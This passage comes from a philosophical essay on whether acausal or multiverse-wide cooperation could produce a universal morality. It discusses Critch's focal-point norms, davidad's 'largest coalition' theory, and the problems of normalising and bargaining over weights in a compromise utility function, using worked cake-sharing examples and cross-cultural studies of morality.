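Critch appeals mainly to self-interest to explain why civilisations that recognise these norms would follow them. A civilisation that follows simple, recognisable norms will have more potential partners and will avoid the continuing burden of hostile relations. He does not think these reasons are strong enough to make AI systems follow such norms automatically. The reasons have some force if civilisations might meet, but it is less clear why the norms should matter to civilisations that never can. One commenter on the essay questions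 whether anything selects for good behaviour towards civilisations with no causal connection to one's own. Critch replies that the distinction between causal and acausal effects will eventually stop mattering in ethics. Until then, an agent who follows these norms for the sake of beings in other universes needs the evidential reasoning behind multiverse-wide cooperation.

Habryka, another commenter, suggests that the method may undermine itself. If beings had to choose between "act on your own sense of morality" and "act on the cosmic Schelling answer", the first would probably be the focal choice because the argument for it is simpler. Critch agrees that people should act on their own morality, all things considered, and asks only that they include the cosmic Schelling answer in what they consider.

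### Objections and replies

Critch accepts that anyone who imagines aliens may simply project her own intuitions onto them. His main defence is that the argument starts from the norms civilisations need in order to function, not from what particular aliens might value. As a further check, he recommends looking for focal answers that conflict with our intuitions.

This defence depends on how well we understand what civilisations could be like. Dai, who had earlier raised the idea of a global trade in preferences, described a possible civilisation that doesn't fit it. He uses AI agents to write software, and he constantly shuts them down and takes back their resources, as they do with agents of their own. A whole civilisation could work this way, with countless agents serving one central superintelligence. Waiting for permission before taking resources would often waste them, so its members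 might think stealing is good or never see it as a moral issue. Dai concludes that the norm against stealing depends on local conditions, such as differences in values that a civilisation cannot remove.

Critch first asked how often Dai intervenes, since an agent whose output someone else constantly takes over is hardly a separate agent. He also said he chose the example of stealing because he had been working on a mathematical account of the boundaries between agents and their surroundings and needed an English word for taking things across one, not because humans care about stealing. Finally, the rules of the game require everyone to answer this question, even if they would not have raised it themselves.

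The last reply protects the claim but makes it less interesting. Members of Dai's civilisation could probably work out that "bad" is the winning answer, but the norm would play no role in their lives. Critch would still call it a norm, since he uses the word even for rules that nobody follows, such as one in favour of eating uranium with applesauce on Tuesday afternoons. A universal morality in this sense could consist largely of rules that most beings have never needed.

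The wording of the question matters too. One commenter argues that a civilisation that robs outsiders would find Critch's question unnatural, because it combines stealing from insiders with stealing from outsiders. If we asked about each separately, the commenter says, the focal answers would be that the first is bad and the second is good. Critch replies that groups are themselves members of larger groups, which theft between them damages in the same way. He still expects "bad" in both cases, though he concedes that beings might agree it is better to rob outsiders than insiders. But his reply doesn't apply to a civilisation that has absorbed all its neighbours and will never meet anyone else, because it doesn't belong to a larger group.

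The choice of population can also change the answer. One reader, who has lived in Paris for most of their life, thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. When the same reader asked Google's Gemini model, it gave the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French. Two people with different ideas of "every plausible civilisation" might likewise arrive at different norms. A commenter on *acausal normalcy* would count only those who honestly try to work out the norms and follow them, as in ECL. That would exclude exploiters, but the norms would then be universal only among beings who already wanted norms.

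Critch suggests a way to make the choice of distribution less arbitrary. One starts with any distribution D over possible minds, asks each mind which distribution it would consider general, and averages the replies to get a new distribution, D′. One then repeats the process with D′. He thinks it more likely than not that "stealing is bad" would be focal at every stage, provided nobody picked D to get that result.

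A commenter objects that this process might give nearly all the weight to minds that consider only themselves. Suppose solipsists start with half the weight and assign all of it to their own kind, while open-minded beings start with the other half and divide it equally between the two kinds. The solipsists' share rises to 75% after one round and 87.5% after two, and it keeps approaching 100%. Critch replies that civilisations do better when their members take account of one another, which suggests that solipsists would be rare. But in this model, the solipsists' share approaches 100% however rare they are at the start, as long as the others keep giving them some fixed fraction of their weight.

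### How much the verdicts settle

Suppose a doctor can save a frightened patient only by lying to her about the treatment. Everyone may agree that lying counts against a plan and healing counts in its favour. But a doctor who thinks lying is a minor fault will lie, while one who thinks it is almost never permissible will not. Both accept the same all-else-equal verdicts, which establish whether something counts for or against an action but not how much. Critch does not expect easy agreement about exceptions such as war and self-defence. If agents knew the weights in a compromise utility function, they could at least use it to rank the doctor's two options.

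The verdicts that Critch considers easiest to establish are that honesty, healing and mutually beneficial trade are good, and that lying, stealing and killing are bad. Hardly any serious moral view conflicts with them. Even these verdicts depend partly on the definitions, since Critch's definition of stealing includes the disruption it causes. He replies that the basic argument has to be almost trivial for beings everywhere to recognise it. That is a fair reply, but the argument's near-triviality also explains why its results are so uncontroversial.

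The method is less helpful on questions where people disagree. Critch considers whether it is good or bad to punish a man for a loving sexual relationship with another man, a question human societies have answered differently. He guesses that the cosmic answer is "bad", but the argument is more complex because beings elsewhere may have nothing that corresponds to maleness or human sexuality. He also points out that a focal answer exists unless the population splits exactly in half. A majority of 50.1% would therefore settle the answer, even though views would hardly have converged.

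A few verdicts would be more substantive. Critch is fairly sure that it is focally bad to threaten another civilisation to take its resources for one's own values. This counts against the view that having the right values justifies conquest, but leaves room for local moralities. A commenter expects that exploiting conscious beings who have no power would be judged "good". Critch guesses "bad", because beings would want protection in case they became powerless themselves. But the powerful also have a simple reason to reject a norm against exploitation, since the victims cannot retaliate. Neither answer therefore has the clear advantage that "stealing is bad" had.

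### davidad's largest coalition

Other writers expect much more than minimal norms. In the dialogue with tutor vals, davidad, who directs an AI safety programme at the British research agency ARIA, proposes that a way of being is ethical because the "largest coalition" of minds across the multiverse selects for it. The coalition's members do so by choosing which worlds to simulate.

The proposal requires an unusual metaphysics. davidad holds that every logically consistent world exists, a view close to that of the physicist Max Tegmark. But some worlds have more of what davidad calls "reality-juice", and the more a world has, the more we should expect to find ourselves in it. A world gains reality-juice when minds elsewhere simulate it. Any computable world with unlimited resources can simulate any other, so davidad expects us to live in a computable world. The reason to believe this is that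 it makes sense of several old puzzles, such as why there is something rather than nothing. These assumptions are much more speculative than the large universe that multiverse-wide cooperation requires.

davidad compares the process to PageRank, Google's early method of ranking web pages, under which a page gained rank from links, especially links from highly ranked pages. Groups of websites exploited it by linking to one another. Minds could do something similar by simulating those who would simulate them in return. In a toy model, each world starts with one unit of reality-juice and adds half of its own total to whichever world it simulates. If two worlds simulate each other, each has a total m = 1 + m/2, so m = 2. A world that nobody simulates has only 1.

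In this model, though, a world that simulated only itself would also reach 2, and so would a pair of worlds devoted to cruelty. The mechanism rewards mutual support of any kind, so the ethical content has to come from elsewhere. davidad derives it from four properties that the coalition's policy would need:

- Minds must be able to work it out without huge resources, as with any focal point.
- It must leave every party better off, because nobody can send an invasion force to another universe.
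- It must bring diverse minds together, since a coalition open to few kinds of mind can gain reality-juice from few worlds.
- It must make use of information from the worlds it simulates. If the result does not depend on what happens in a world, a cheaper computation could replace the simulation.

davidad infers that the good is a kind of flourishing that benefits everyone, in which minds explore many possible futures and combine what they learn. For example, aliens who simulated Earth might discover forms of art that they could never have invented with their own senses.

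The second property is doubtful because one mind could coerce another without invasion, for example by threatening to run simulations that the other would hate. The last two properties explain why distant minds might want our world to be varied and informative, but not why they would want its inhabitants to be happy, since they might learn more from a history full of wars than from a peaceful one.

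davidad also rejects the form that the bargaining argument gives to morality, and describes optimising for any single measure of the world as essentially "the root of all evil". A weighted sum of utilities is such a measure. The few writers who expect acausal reasoning to produce a universal ethic therefore disagree about whether it would be something to maximise at all.

Hard cases help test whether a theory like this has definite content. In davidad and Alfour's *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), Gabriel Alfour argues that nobody has discovered a general concept of the good, and that a real discovery would help settle questions such as abortion and embryo selection. davidad replies that abortion in the first few weeks has almost no moral weight, and that improving the genes of future children is good if it is voluntary and expands the gene pool. Alfour disputes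 both answers, objecting for instance that whether a gene pool has expanded depends on how one measures it. Neither of davidad's answers obviously follows from the four properties.

A commenter on the dialogue with tutor vals calls the theory a "promissory note" and asks how robust the definition of the largest coalition is and whether that coalition is compatible with human flourishing in the near term. davidad acknowledges that nobody has written a complete account of the theory, and he regards Critch's views on acausal questions as the closest to this theory.

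## Whether the compromise is determinate

Even if every participant agrees to maximise one impartial weighted sum, they still have to arrive at the same weights without communicating. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, and a participant who wants to be impartial still needs some measure of how much each agent stands to gain or lose.

### Equal weights need a common scale

Harsanyi proposed giving every utility function the same weight. But utility functions have no natural unit, as the earlier cake-sharing example showed, so whoever chooses the units also chooses the weights. Oesterheld calls this "passing the buck".

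Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain why preferences alone don't provide a common unit. Emily and Faruk each rank all possible states of affairs, but in different orders, and the rankings don't show how a step in one compares with a step in the other. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters could compare Emily's and Faruk's brain states instead, but a compromise built on that comparison would already assume the kind of moral theory it was supposed to produce.

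Harsanyi hoped to find a unit in extended preferences, such as a preference for being Makena and eating meat over being Laurence and eating fish. If all rational and informed people had the same extended preferences, these would put everyone on one scale. Greaves and Lederman argue that such people would not all share them. In their example, Olga and Neil disagree about whether it is better to be an academic with an academic's values or a banker with a banker's values, and more information need not change either one's mind.

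A theory could handle such disagreements by overriding what some people want for their own lives. It could instead compare two lives only when everyone agrees which is better, but then hardly any lives would be comparable. Or it could define rationality so that rational people must agree, but then what Robert would rationally prefer could depend on whether Sarah exists. Greaves and Lederman find all three options unattractive, and their examples involve only humans.

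### Scaling by range or by variance

Participants who can't find a true scale might still settle on a fair rule for choosing one. The simplest such rule is range normalisation, which sets each agent's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1.

Maximising the sum of these scores favours some kinds of preference over others. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares mostly about a state of the world that can hardly ever be reached, so nearly everything else scores close to 0 for him. A second agent divides outcomes into good and bad and is indifferent within each class, so many ordinary choices make a large difference to her score. If both agents maximise the sum, they will follow the second agent's preferences almost every time, and the first may have no reason to join the compromise.

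MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, find the same bias in a formally identical problem, where one person is unsure which moral theory is right. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. If both theories are given the same range, a lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. Sophie then must not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her confidence in the second theory is only 0.000001%.

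MacAskill and colleagues want a rule that gives each theory or person an "equal say". They prefer variance normalisation, which scales utilities so that each agent's options have the same variance, a measure of how widely the utilities spread around their average. They try two ways of making "equal say" precise, and only variance normalisation follows from reasonable assumptions in both. It gives the agent with the rare goal more weight than range normalisation does, because most of his options have similar utilities.

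Stuart Armstrong worked on the problem with all three, but reports in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that they found no rule clearly superior to the rest. He thinks range normalisation has the best formal properties, despite being the crudest rule. One of his objections to variance is that irrelevant details can change it. Suppose Ann cares only about option A, Ben only about option B, and neither wants option C. Their utilities have the same variance, so A and B tie. If A is then listed twice, once in blue ink and once in black, Ann's variance rises from 0.22 to 0.25, and Ben's falls from 0.22 to 0.19. The rule scales up Ben's utilities to compensate, so B wins, although nothing that Ann or Ben cares about has changed.

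Armstrong finds a third rule most appealing, which equalises the distance between the average option and the best. MacAskill and colleagues reject it because it gives more weight to someone who fears a few disasters than to someone who hopes, just as strongly, for a few triumphs. If four people who worked on the question together prefer different rules, it is hard to be confident that strangers in other universes will all choose the same one.

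Even participants who chose variance could calculate different weights. If they rescale everyone's utilities anew for each decision, their choices can go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. MacAskill and colleagues therefore measure the spread across all the decisions a person might face, weighted by how likely she thought each one was before she had any evidence. Participants who began with different probabilities would get different weights.

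### Why some agents would refuse

Range and variance normalisation also ignore what each agent would get without a compromise. Oesterheld illustrates this problem for range normalisation with a millionaire and a beggar who want different things. Suppose, for example, that the millionaire faces ten choices and the beggar faces one. In each choice, the person choosing can keep something worth 1 to them or give the other person something worth 1.2 to that person. Without a compromise, the millionaire gets 10 and the beggar gets 1.

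The millionaire's utility ranges from 0 to 11.2 and the beggar's from 0 to 13, so range normalisation gives the millionaire's utility about 1.16 times the weight of the beggar's. Variance normalisation gives almost exactly the same ratio if every combination of choices is equally likely. Because a gift is worth 1.2 times what the giver gives up, which is more than this ratio, both rules recommend giving every time. The beggar then has 12 and the millionaire 1.2. If each made only one gift, the millionaire would have 10.2 and the beggar 1.2, and both would be better off than on their own.

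*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* includes a similar objection to variance normalisation. In Treutlein's example, one player can give up 1 to provide 3 for another, who has nothing useful to offer in return. Their utilities have equal variance, so the rule requires the first player to make the sacrifice. A defender could answer that the first player has nothing to gain from any agreement and so was never a participant, but that answer doesn't work for the millionaire, who could gain from a modest exchange.

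Oesterheld therefore suggests choosing weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise. For participant i, the gain would be

E[uᵢ if everyone adopts the compromise] − E[uᵢ if there is no compromise]

Oesterheld is not sure that the second term is the right baseline. An evidential reasoner might instead use the outcome she expects if she defects, which depends on how her choice correlates with everyone else's. Another possible baseline is a compromise that includes everyone except her. On that baseline, her joining may add nothing if someone already in the compromise shares her values, but it would be odd to give a value less weight because it is popular. Oesterheld thinks the gains should probably be proportional to the resources behind each value, which requires a further measure of power.

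Without a common scale, nobody can tell whether two gains are equal, so the original difficulty returns. But a mistake about the scale does less harm here, because everyone still gains something.

### A cake that no weights can divide

In some cases no set of weights reliably produces a gain for everyone. In Oesterheld's example, three players who reason alike each own some cake. Player 1 has one strawberry cake and one vanilla, player 2 has three vanilla cakes, and player 3 has one strawberry. Each can send cake to the others, but they cannot communicate. Their utilities are s + 2v for player 1, 4s + v for player 2 and s + v for player 3, where s and v are the amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake the player receives.

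If they all keep what they have, they get 3, 3 and 1. They would all do better if, for example, player 1 had one strawberry and two vanilla, player 2 had one strawberry and player 3 had two vanilla, which would give them 5, 4 and 2.

If they all maximise a weighted sum, all the cake of each flavour should go to the player for whom it adds most to the sum. With two flavours, at most two players get cake, so somebody gets nothing. If the players simply add up the utilities above, player 2 gets all the strawberry, player 1 gets all the vanilla, and player 3 loses the one cake she had. Range normalisation gives the same result.

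The only exceptions are ties. Suppose the weights are 2 for player 1, 1 for player 2 and 4 for player 3. A strawberry cake then adds 4 to the sum if it goes to player 2 or player 3, and a vanilla cake adds 4 if it goes to player 1 or player 3. The total is 24 however the players divide the cakes within those pairs, so player 3 could get every cake or none. All three players could therefore agree to maximize the sum and still not know who should get each cake.

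The same thing happens with the millionaire and the beggar. Both can gain only if the millionaire's utility is weighted exactly 1.2 times as heavily as the beggar's, and at that ratio the weighted sum is the same no matter how many gifts the millionaire makes.

Ties like these arise because each additional cake is worth as much as the last. Treutlein proves that when returns diminish in a suitable way, each efficient outcome determines exactly what every player does. He expects most real cases to be of this kind because exact ties should be rare. But the cake players can all gain only if the weights are tied, so their tie is not a coincidence. Some serious values also lack diminishing returns. Someone who wants the greatest total happiness, for example, values the billionth happy life as much as the first.

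### Choosing an outcome first

Treutlein prefers to choose an outcome directly and then derive the weights from it. The model includes the players, the actions open to each, their utilities, and a disagreement point, which is what each player gets if there is no agreement. A bargaining solution is a rule that uses this information to select one achievable outcome.

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. Multiplying one player's utility by ten multiplies every product by ten and does not change which outcome is best, so the players need no common scale. The solution also never leaves anyone worse off than without an agreement. In the earlier example, where Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, it gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.8. They reach this outcome by giving Bob's utility about 1.9 times the weight of Alice's,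 so the solution supplies the weights that the efficiency proof left open.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every player the same fraction of her largest possible gain. It gives Alice about 11 and Bob about 4, which is very close to the Nash result.

The difference is larger for the cake players. Each player's best outcome is getting all the cake, which would be worth 10, 12 and 6 to them respectively. The table gives the utilities under each rule, with equal gains calculated on the utility scales above.

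| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Equal weights | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Equal gains | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Nash | 4.8 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 4.8 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

Each of the last three rules benefits everyone and wastes no cake, but player 2 would choose Nash and player 3 would choose equal gains. If we multiply player 2's utility by ten and equalise gains again, she gets about 3.2 instead of 4.6 in the original units, while the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky results stay the same.

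Even the Nash outcome does not fully settle what the players should do. It gives player 3 a third of a strawberry cake, which she could keep from her own or receive from player 1. If she gives all of hers away and player 1 sends none, she gets no strawberry cake. If she keeps a third and player 1 also sends her one, player 2 gets less than the solution assigns. Treutlein expects the players to look for a focal point among the possible ways of dividing the contributions.

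#### The case for the Nash solution

Treutlein thinks the Nash solution is the more likely focal point, partly because of a case in which two of three players share a goal. The players start with utilities of 2, 2 and 1, and have one more unit to divide between the shared goal and the third player's goal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half a unit to each goal, as if the first two players were one person. The Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared goal and one third to the other. Treutlein considers the Nash division fairer, because three players with three different goals would each have received a third.

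The Nash solution also follows from a few plausible conditions. It must be efficient, it must not depend on the units of utility or on how we number the players, and removing unchosen outcomes must not change the result. In a model of haggling where two people take turns making offers and each refusal carries a small risk that the talks collapse, their agreement approaches the Nash solution as that risk approaches zero.

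Treutlein adds that scholarly searches find more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on its rival, but concedes that this may be because Nash published first and is more famous. The paper count is therefore weak evidence about civilisations that have never heard of Nash. The better argument is that maximising a product is simple, so other civilisations might also discover the Nash solution before its rival. Since no actual bargaining takes place between universes, it is uncertain whether results about bargaining apply there.

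Evidential reasoning alone does not select the Nash solution. Treutlein examines dependency equilibria, in which each player does as well as possible given what her own action indicates about the others. Any outcome that everyone prefers to ordinary non-cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium if the players have suitable beliefs. For the cake players, this includes all three mutually beneficial rows in the table. It is rational for each player to follow the Nash solution if she expects the others to follow it only when she does, but the same is true of equal gains.

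The disagreement point, or what happens if the players fail to agree, is also uncertain. If all the cake spoiled, the Nash solution would give the players 4, 8 and 2. Treutlein's default disagreement point is the outcome in which everyone pursues her own values. In another version of the theory, players strengthen their bargaining position by choosing in advance what they will do if agreement fails, which amounts to making threats. Distant agents don't make explicit threats, but they don't bargain explicitly either, and Treutlein leaves open whether threats should affect the result.

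So far each player has known what the others want. In Treutlein's fuller model, each knows only her own "type" (her values and circumstances) and assigns probabilities to the others' types. What counts as a gain now depends on these probabilities. To keep the model manageable, Treutlein assumes that the players would all have assigned the same probabilities before learning their own types.

### When the participants strike the bargain

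Another of Oesterheld's cake examples shows that the compromise can depend on when the participants agree to it. Agent 1 values strawberry cake at 2 and vanilla at 1, while agent 2 values vanilla at 2 and strawberry at 1. Tomorrow both can operate a distant machine that makes only one flavour, but they don't yet know which. Each must then choose between sending herself one unit and sending the other agent 1.2 units. They reason alike and can't communicate.

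The machine turns out to make vanilla. Without a compromise, each agent takes one unit, which is worth 1 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2.

Suppose instead that they settled on equal weights the day before, when their positions were symmetrical. Agent 1 adds 1 to the sum if she keeps her unit and 2.4 if she sends cake to agent 2, so she sends it. Agent 2 adds 2 if he keeps his unit and 1.2 if he sends cake, so he keeps it. He ends up with 2.2 units, worth 4.4 to him, and she gets nothing.

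They could also choose the weights after they learn the flavour. Since agent 2 values every unit twice as much, a natural choice is to count agent 1's utility double. With these weights, keeping scores 2 for either agent and sending scores 2.4, so both send. Agent 1 gets 1.2 and agent 2 gets 2.4, each 20% more than with no compromise.

Before they know the flavour, each agent has an even chance of being in either position, so the expected values are the averages of the two results.

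| Policy | Agent 1, if vanilla | Agent 2, if vanilla | Each agent, beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Equal weights set beforehand | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Weights reset afterwards | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Both agents would choose equal weights before learning the flavour, but agent 1 would prefer no compromise after learning it. The Nash solution likewise gives the division worth 2.2 to each if they bargain before learning the flavour and the one worth 1.2 and 2.4 if they bargain afterwards.

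In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) proves that any efficient rule satisfying a linearity condition must be utilitarian. The condition can be read as requiring the rule to give the same answer before and after uncertainty is resolved. A fixed weighted sum meets this requirement but can leave someone with nothing, as it did agent 1. Bargaining solutions protect her, but their recommendations change as the agents learn more.

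#### The updateless reply

Oesterheld answers that the agents should be updateless and keep to the policy they would have chosen beforehand. If they expect to reset the weights, each loses 0.4 in expected utility. An agent who learns that she is on the losing side should therefore still send the cake, for the same reason someone might pay in counterfactual mugging.

Oesterheld also doubts that the weights would change much in practice. Someone who finds that the compromise sets back her values in her own universe learns almost nothing about how it affects them elsewhere. To justify new weights, she would need reliable knowledge of the choices that participants face across the multiverse. This makes the problem less urgent for humans, but participants still need some estimate of those choices to set the original weights.

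The agents also have to decide how far back to set the starting point of their bargain. Lukas Gloor discusses this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, using the example of two brothers who must share a pizza. Before they knew who would be hungrier, both might have agreed that the hungrier one should get more. Gloor considers two starting points for a bargain across the multiverse. One is the moment when someone first understood the case for updatelessness, which will come at different times for different agents. The other is a state of ignorance that includes even facts of logic, and Gloor admits to not understanding what that would involve.

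Gloor also points out that people usually have a rough idea of whether an early bargain would favour their values. In the cake machine example, if agent 1 thinks the chance of strawberry is p, she expects 4.4p from equal weights set beforehand and 1.2 + 1.2p from weights reset afterwards, so she prefers the early bargain only if p is greater than 3/8. A slightly pessimistic agent therefore has reason to wait, and an agent who signs early because she is optimistic can't treat her decision as evidence that a pessimist will sign too.

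The problem is harder if the agents have different beliefs. Suppose each is 90% sure that the machine will make their own favourite flavour. Both will be very happy with the early bargain because each expects 3.96 from it, although it will produce a total of only 4.4. Their agreement rests on their disagreement about which flavour the machine will make. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish respecting unanimous preferences before the uncertainty is resolved from respecting them afterwards. They also stress that Harsanyi's theorem extends poorly to the framework economists usually use, in which people have their own probabilities. MacAskill and colleagues note that if people disagree about the probabilities, a collective ranking can't always be both coherent and faithful to their unanimous preferences.

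The participants could try to combine their beliefs as well as their values. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that, under mild conditions, a group can act like one rational agent only if it adds its members' values and multiplies their beliefs. For example, if one agent gives strawberry a 90% chance and the other gives it 50%, multiplying with equal influence produces 75%, while ordinary averaging would produce 70%. This result narrows the form of the bargain but does not provide a scale for adding the values.

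### Which recommendations survive

Oesterheld thinks cooperation can start without an exact solution. Most people can reach fair agreements without knowing any game theory, and nobody can write down a precise utility function for an alien, or even for a human. The compromise will have to be vague in practice, so participants may do better with rules of thumb. If these rules hold under most reasonable weights, the disagreements about normalisation matter less.

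Some recommendations don't depend on how much weight each participant's values get. If an action helps one participant and makes nobody worse off, it is worth taking under any set of positive weights. Oesterheld quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that charities campaigning for and against gun control could agree to cancel out some of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support. If the two campaigns do offset each other, both sides gain, so the weights again don't matter.

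The rule that one should help others when it takes only a small sacrifice is less secure. In the earlier example, a suffering reducer could give up 1 unit of utility to provide 100 for agents elsewhere. She should do so unless a unit of her own utility counts for at least 100 times as much as a unit of theirs. The rule therefore holds despite large disagreements about the weights when the benefit is much larger than the loss, but someone still has to choose a scale to say that the benefit is 100 and the loss is 1.

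Other rules depend directly on the weights. Oesterheld suggests that participants should not take sides on an issue that divides them equally, and should favour the values with the most at stake in a decision. Following these rules requires some way of measuring the two sides and the stakes. Variance normalisation and equal gains each imply giving special attention to values that participants can rarely help, but range normalisation supports this less.

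Gloor worries that simple rules will predictably favour some participants. The post gives the example of Straightforwardists, whose priorities most others share, and Complicatedists, who get little from the popular projects. If everyone supports whatever benefits many values at once, Complicatedists may lose out even though every project produces a net benefit across all values. Straightforwardists will be tempted to accept rough reasoning as good enough because it favours them. Complicatedists don't share that motive, so Straightforwardists can't count on them to reach the same conclusion. Gloor's partial remedy is for participants to occasionally choose a set of values at random and look for ways to promote it that take few resources.

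A commenter on Armstrong's post proposes leaving most of the bargaining to the future, when people may understand the problem better. For now, each theory might get an equal share of the resources. Waiting avoids locking in a mistake, but in the cake-machine case it reduced each agent's expected utility from 2.2 to 1.8, because by the time the agents bargained they knew who stood to lose.

Rules of thumb are least useful for the disagreements a universal morality would most need to settle. Suppose a project would create a thousand happy lives and one miserable one. One participant cares only about the number of happy lives, and another only about preventing miserable ones. The compromise favours the project if it counts a miserable life as heavily as 500 happy ones, and opposes it if the figure is 2,000. Under range normalisation, the figure depends on how many happy and miserable lives the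 participants could possibly create. Under variance normalisation, it depends on how much those numbers vary across the options they expect to face. The two methods can give very different figures, so two participants could agree on all the facts and on the need for an impartial compromise, and still disagree about whether the project should go ahead.

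## Whose values count and whether the result resembles human morality

Even if the participants settled on a common scale, the terms of the compromise would still depend on who they are and what they want. An agent has an evidential reason to help only those whose decisions correlate with her own, so beings who can't reason superrationally count in the compromise only if some participant cares about them. Even some who do reason this way have values that leave nothing to trade.

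### Five conditions for taking part

Oesterheld gives five conditions that a participant's values must meet.

1. She cares about states of the world, and not only about her own actions or state of mind.
2. She cares about what happens in places where other participants might live.
3. Others can work out what she values in enough detail to act on it.
4. Others have the power to help.
5. Everyone does better if they all help one another than if nobody does.

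The first condition excludes a purely rule-based ethic. If someone believes that she must never lie but doesn't mind how much others lie, a distant agent doesn't benefit her by making people more honest. Few people are like this. In the survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, 44.1% described themselves as deontologists or virtue ethicists, who judge acts largely by rules or character, and 23.6% as consequentialists, who judge them by results. Yet 68.2% would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five. People who refuse to kill usually want fewer killings by others too, and others can help with that. The compromise can therefore include a wish that murder be rare, but not the conviction that one must not commit a murder even to prevent two.

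The second condition excludes egoists and gives less weight to local attachments. Most people in rich countries would save a child from drowning in a nearby pond but give little to distant strangers. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* is stricter and considers only "universe-wide" values. A person has such values if she would base her choices mainly on what happened in distant regions, given enough influence over them. The post adds that she may also have other values, which would not enter the bargain.

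The third condition does not require perfect knowledge. Most people can't describe even their own values in detail, yet they help one another.

Oesterheld illustrates the fourth condition with two imaginary civilisations. The Namuhs are excellent decision theorists, but they care only about other Namuhs. Their bodies could not exist under our physical laws, so nothing we do can help them. The other civilisation consists of brilliant mathematicians who want someone to discover interesting theorems. We know what they want, but they have probably already proved anything we could prove for them.

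A queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel, illustrate the fifth condition. If steel makes either product equally well, the queen gives up one paperclip for every staple she makes, so they gain nothing from trading. If production becomes more efficient as it grows, splitting their efforts would leave them both worse off. Oesterheld thinks such cases are rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible, as when the citizens of one society are both happy and virtuous.

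Together, the conditions favour broad values that strangers can easily understand. Duties to one's own children, promises to friends and personal integrity are central to how most humans live, but they have little place in the compromise, no matter how many participants share them.

### Stated and idealised preferences

It also matters whether the compromise counts what participants want now or what they would want after reflection. In an example of Oesterheld's, a thirsty woman asks Steve for his glass of water, not knowing that it contains poison. She would not want to drink it if she knew. Similarly, some people who approve of eating meat might object if they knew more about animal minds and slaughterhouses. With the same participants, the compromise could therefore favour or oppose meat-eating, depending on whether it idealises their preferences.

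Correcting factual mistakes is the easier part of idealising a person's values. Moral arguments can also change her mind, and the order in which she hears them may determine which views she ends up holding. Oesterheld cites an experiment in which even philosophers showed such order effects. A person may therefore have several possible idealised views, with no single one for other agents to discover.

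People who idealise someone else's values may also steer them towards their own. Oesterheld, who cares mainly about preventing suffering, admits being tempted to think that environmentalists would support intervention in nature if they properly understood how wild animals suffer. But an environmentalist could equally think that Oesterheld would want to leave nature alone after spending more time in beautiful landscapes. Oesterheld proposes idealising each agent's values in the way that agent would approve of. This is fair in principle, but it requires knowing what distant agents think about moral persuasion as well as what they value.

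Because participants live so far apart, Oesterheld counts only what they want for distant places. People often judge distant matters differently from those close to home. Someone may support legal cannabis and still be unhappy if her daughter smokes it. Within that limit, the proposed universal morality includes anything that guides participants' choices, even preferences they would not call moral, such as a wish for alien civilisations to be fascinating or beautiful. If I ignored your preferences of this kind, I would have evidence that others ignore mine.

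### What people value

Oesterheld suggests two ways to estimate the participants' values: studying humans, and studying the processes that give rise to values anywhere.

Moral psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph have tried to classify human concerns, distinguishing care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Almost nobody has studied what people want for alien civilisations, so Oesterheld uses research on the future, another distant subject. Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after some change, such as legal marijuana or a large rise in the number of atheists. People supported policies that they expected to make future citizens more caring and moral. Their expectations about crime, poverty or technology affected their support much less consistently. If other species are similar, the compromise would give great weight to good character, which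 utilitarians value mainly for its effects on welfare. Oesterheld treats the result as tentative, partly because the researchers did not ask about total welfare. Participants may have valued kindness because they expected it to make people happier.

People who already reason superrationally might be a better guide. In surveys of the LessWrong community, members who would take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem outnumber those who would take both by about ten to one. Members are overwhelmingly liberal and show more concern for animals than the average person in a Western industrialised country. But they are early adopters of an unusual idea, and Oesterheld compares them to computer users in 1970, who were very different from the people who use computers today.

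#### Evidence from many societies

Larger studies show how far human moralities agree. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues examined ethnographic accounts of ethics in 60 societies, drawn from more than 600 sources. They looked for seven rules, as the World Economic Forum (2019) reported: help your family, help your group, return favours, be brave, defer to superiors, divide resources and respect others' property. Curry concluded that everyone shares a common moral code. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024), a later study that used software to read accounts from 256 societies, describes the earlier result more cautiously, as finding examples of most of the seven rules in most of the 60 societies. Those societies ranked the rules differently, according to the University of Oxford's *Seven moral rules found all around the world* (2019).

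Studies of living people show a similar pattern. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compares 90 societies. People across these societies largely agreed on which behaviour is vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless, but differed on how much each fault matters. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) describes a study of 25 populations by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, which also found that support for particular moral values varies. All the respondents in that study had enough education to complete an online survey, so the full range may be wider.

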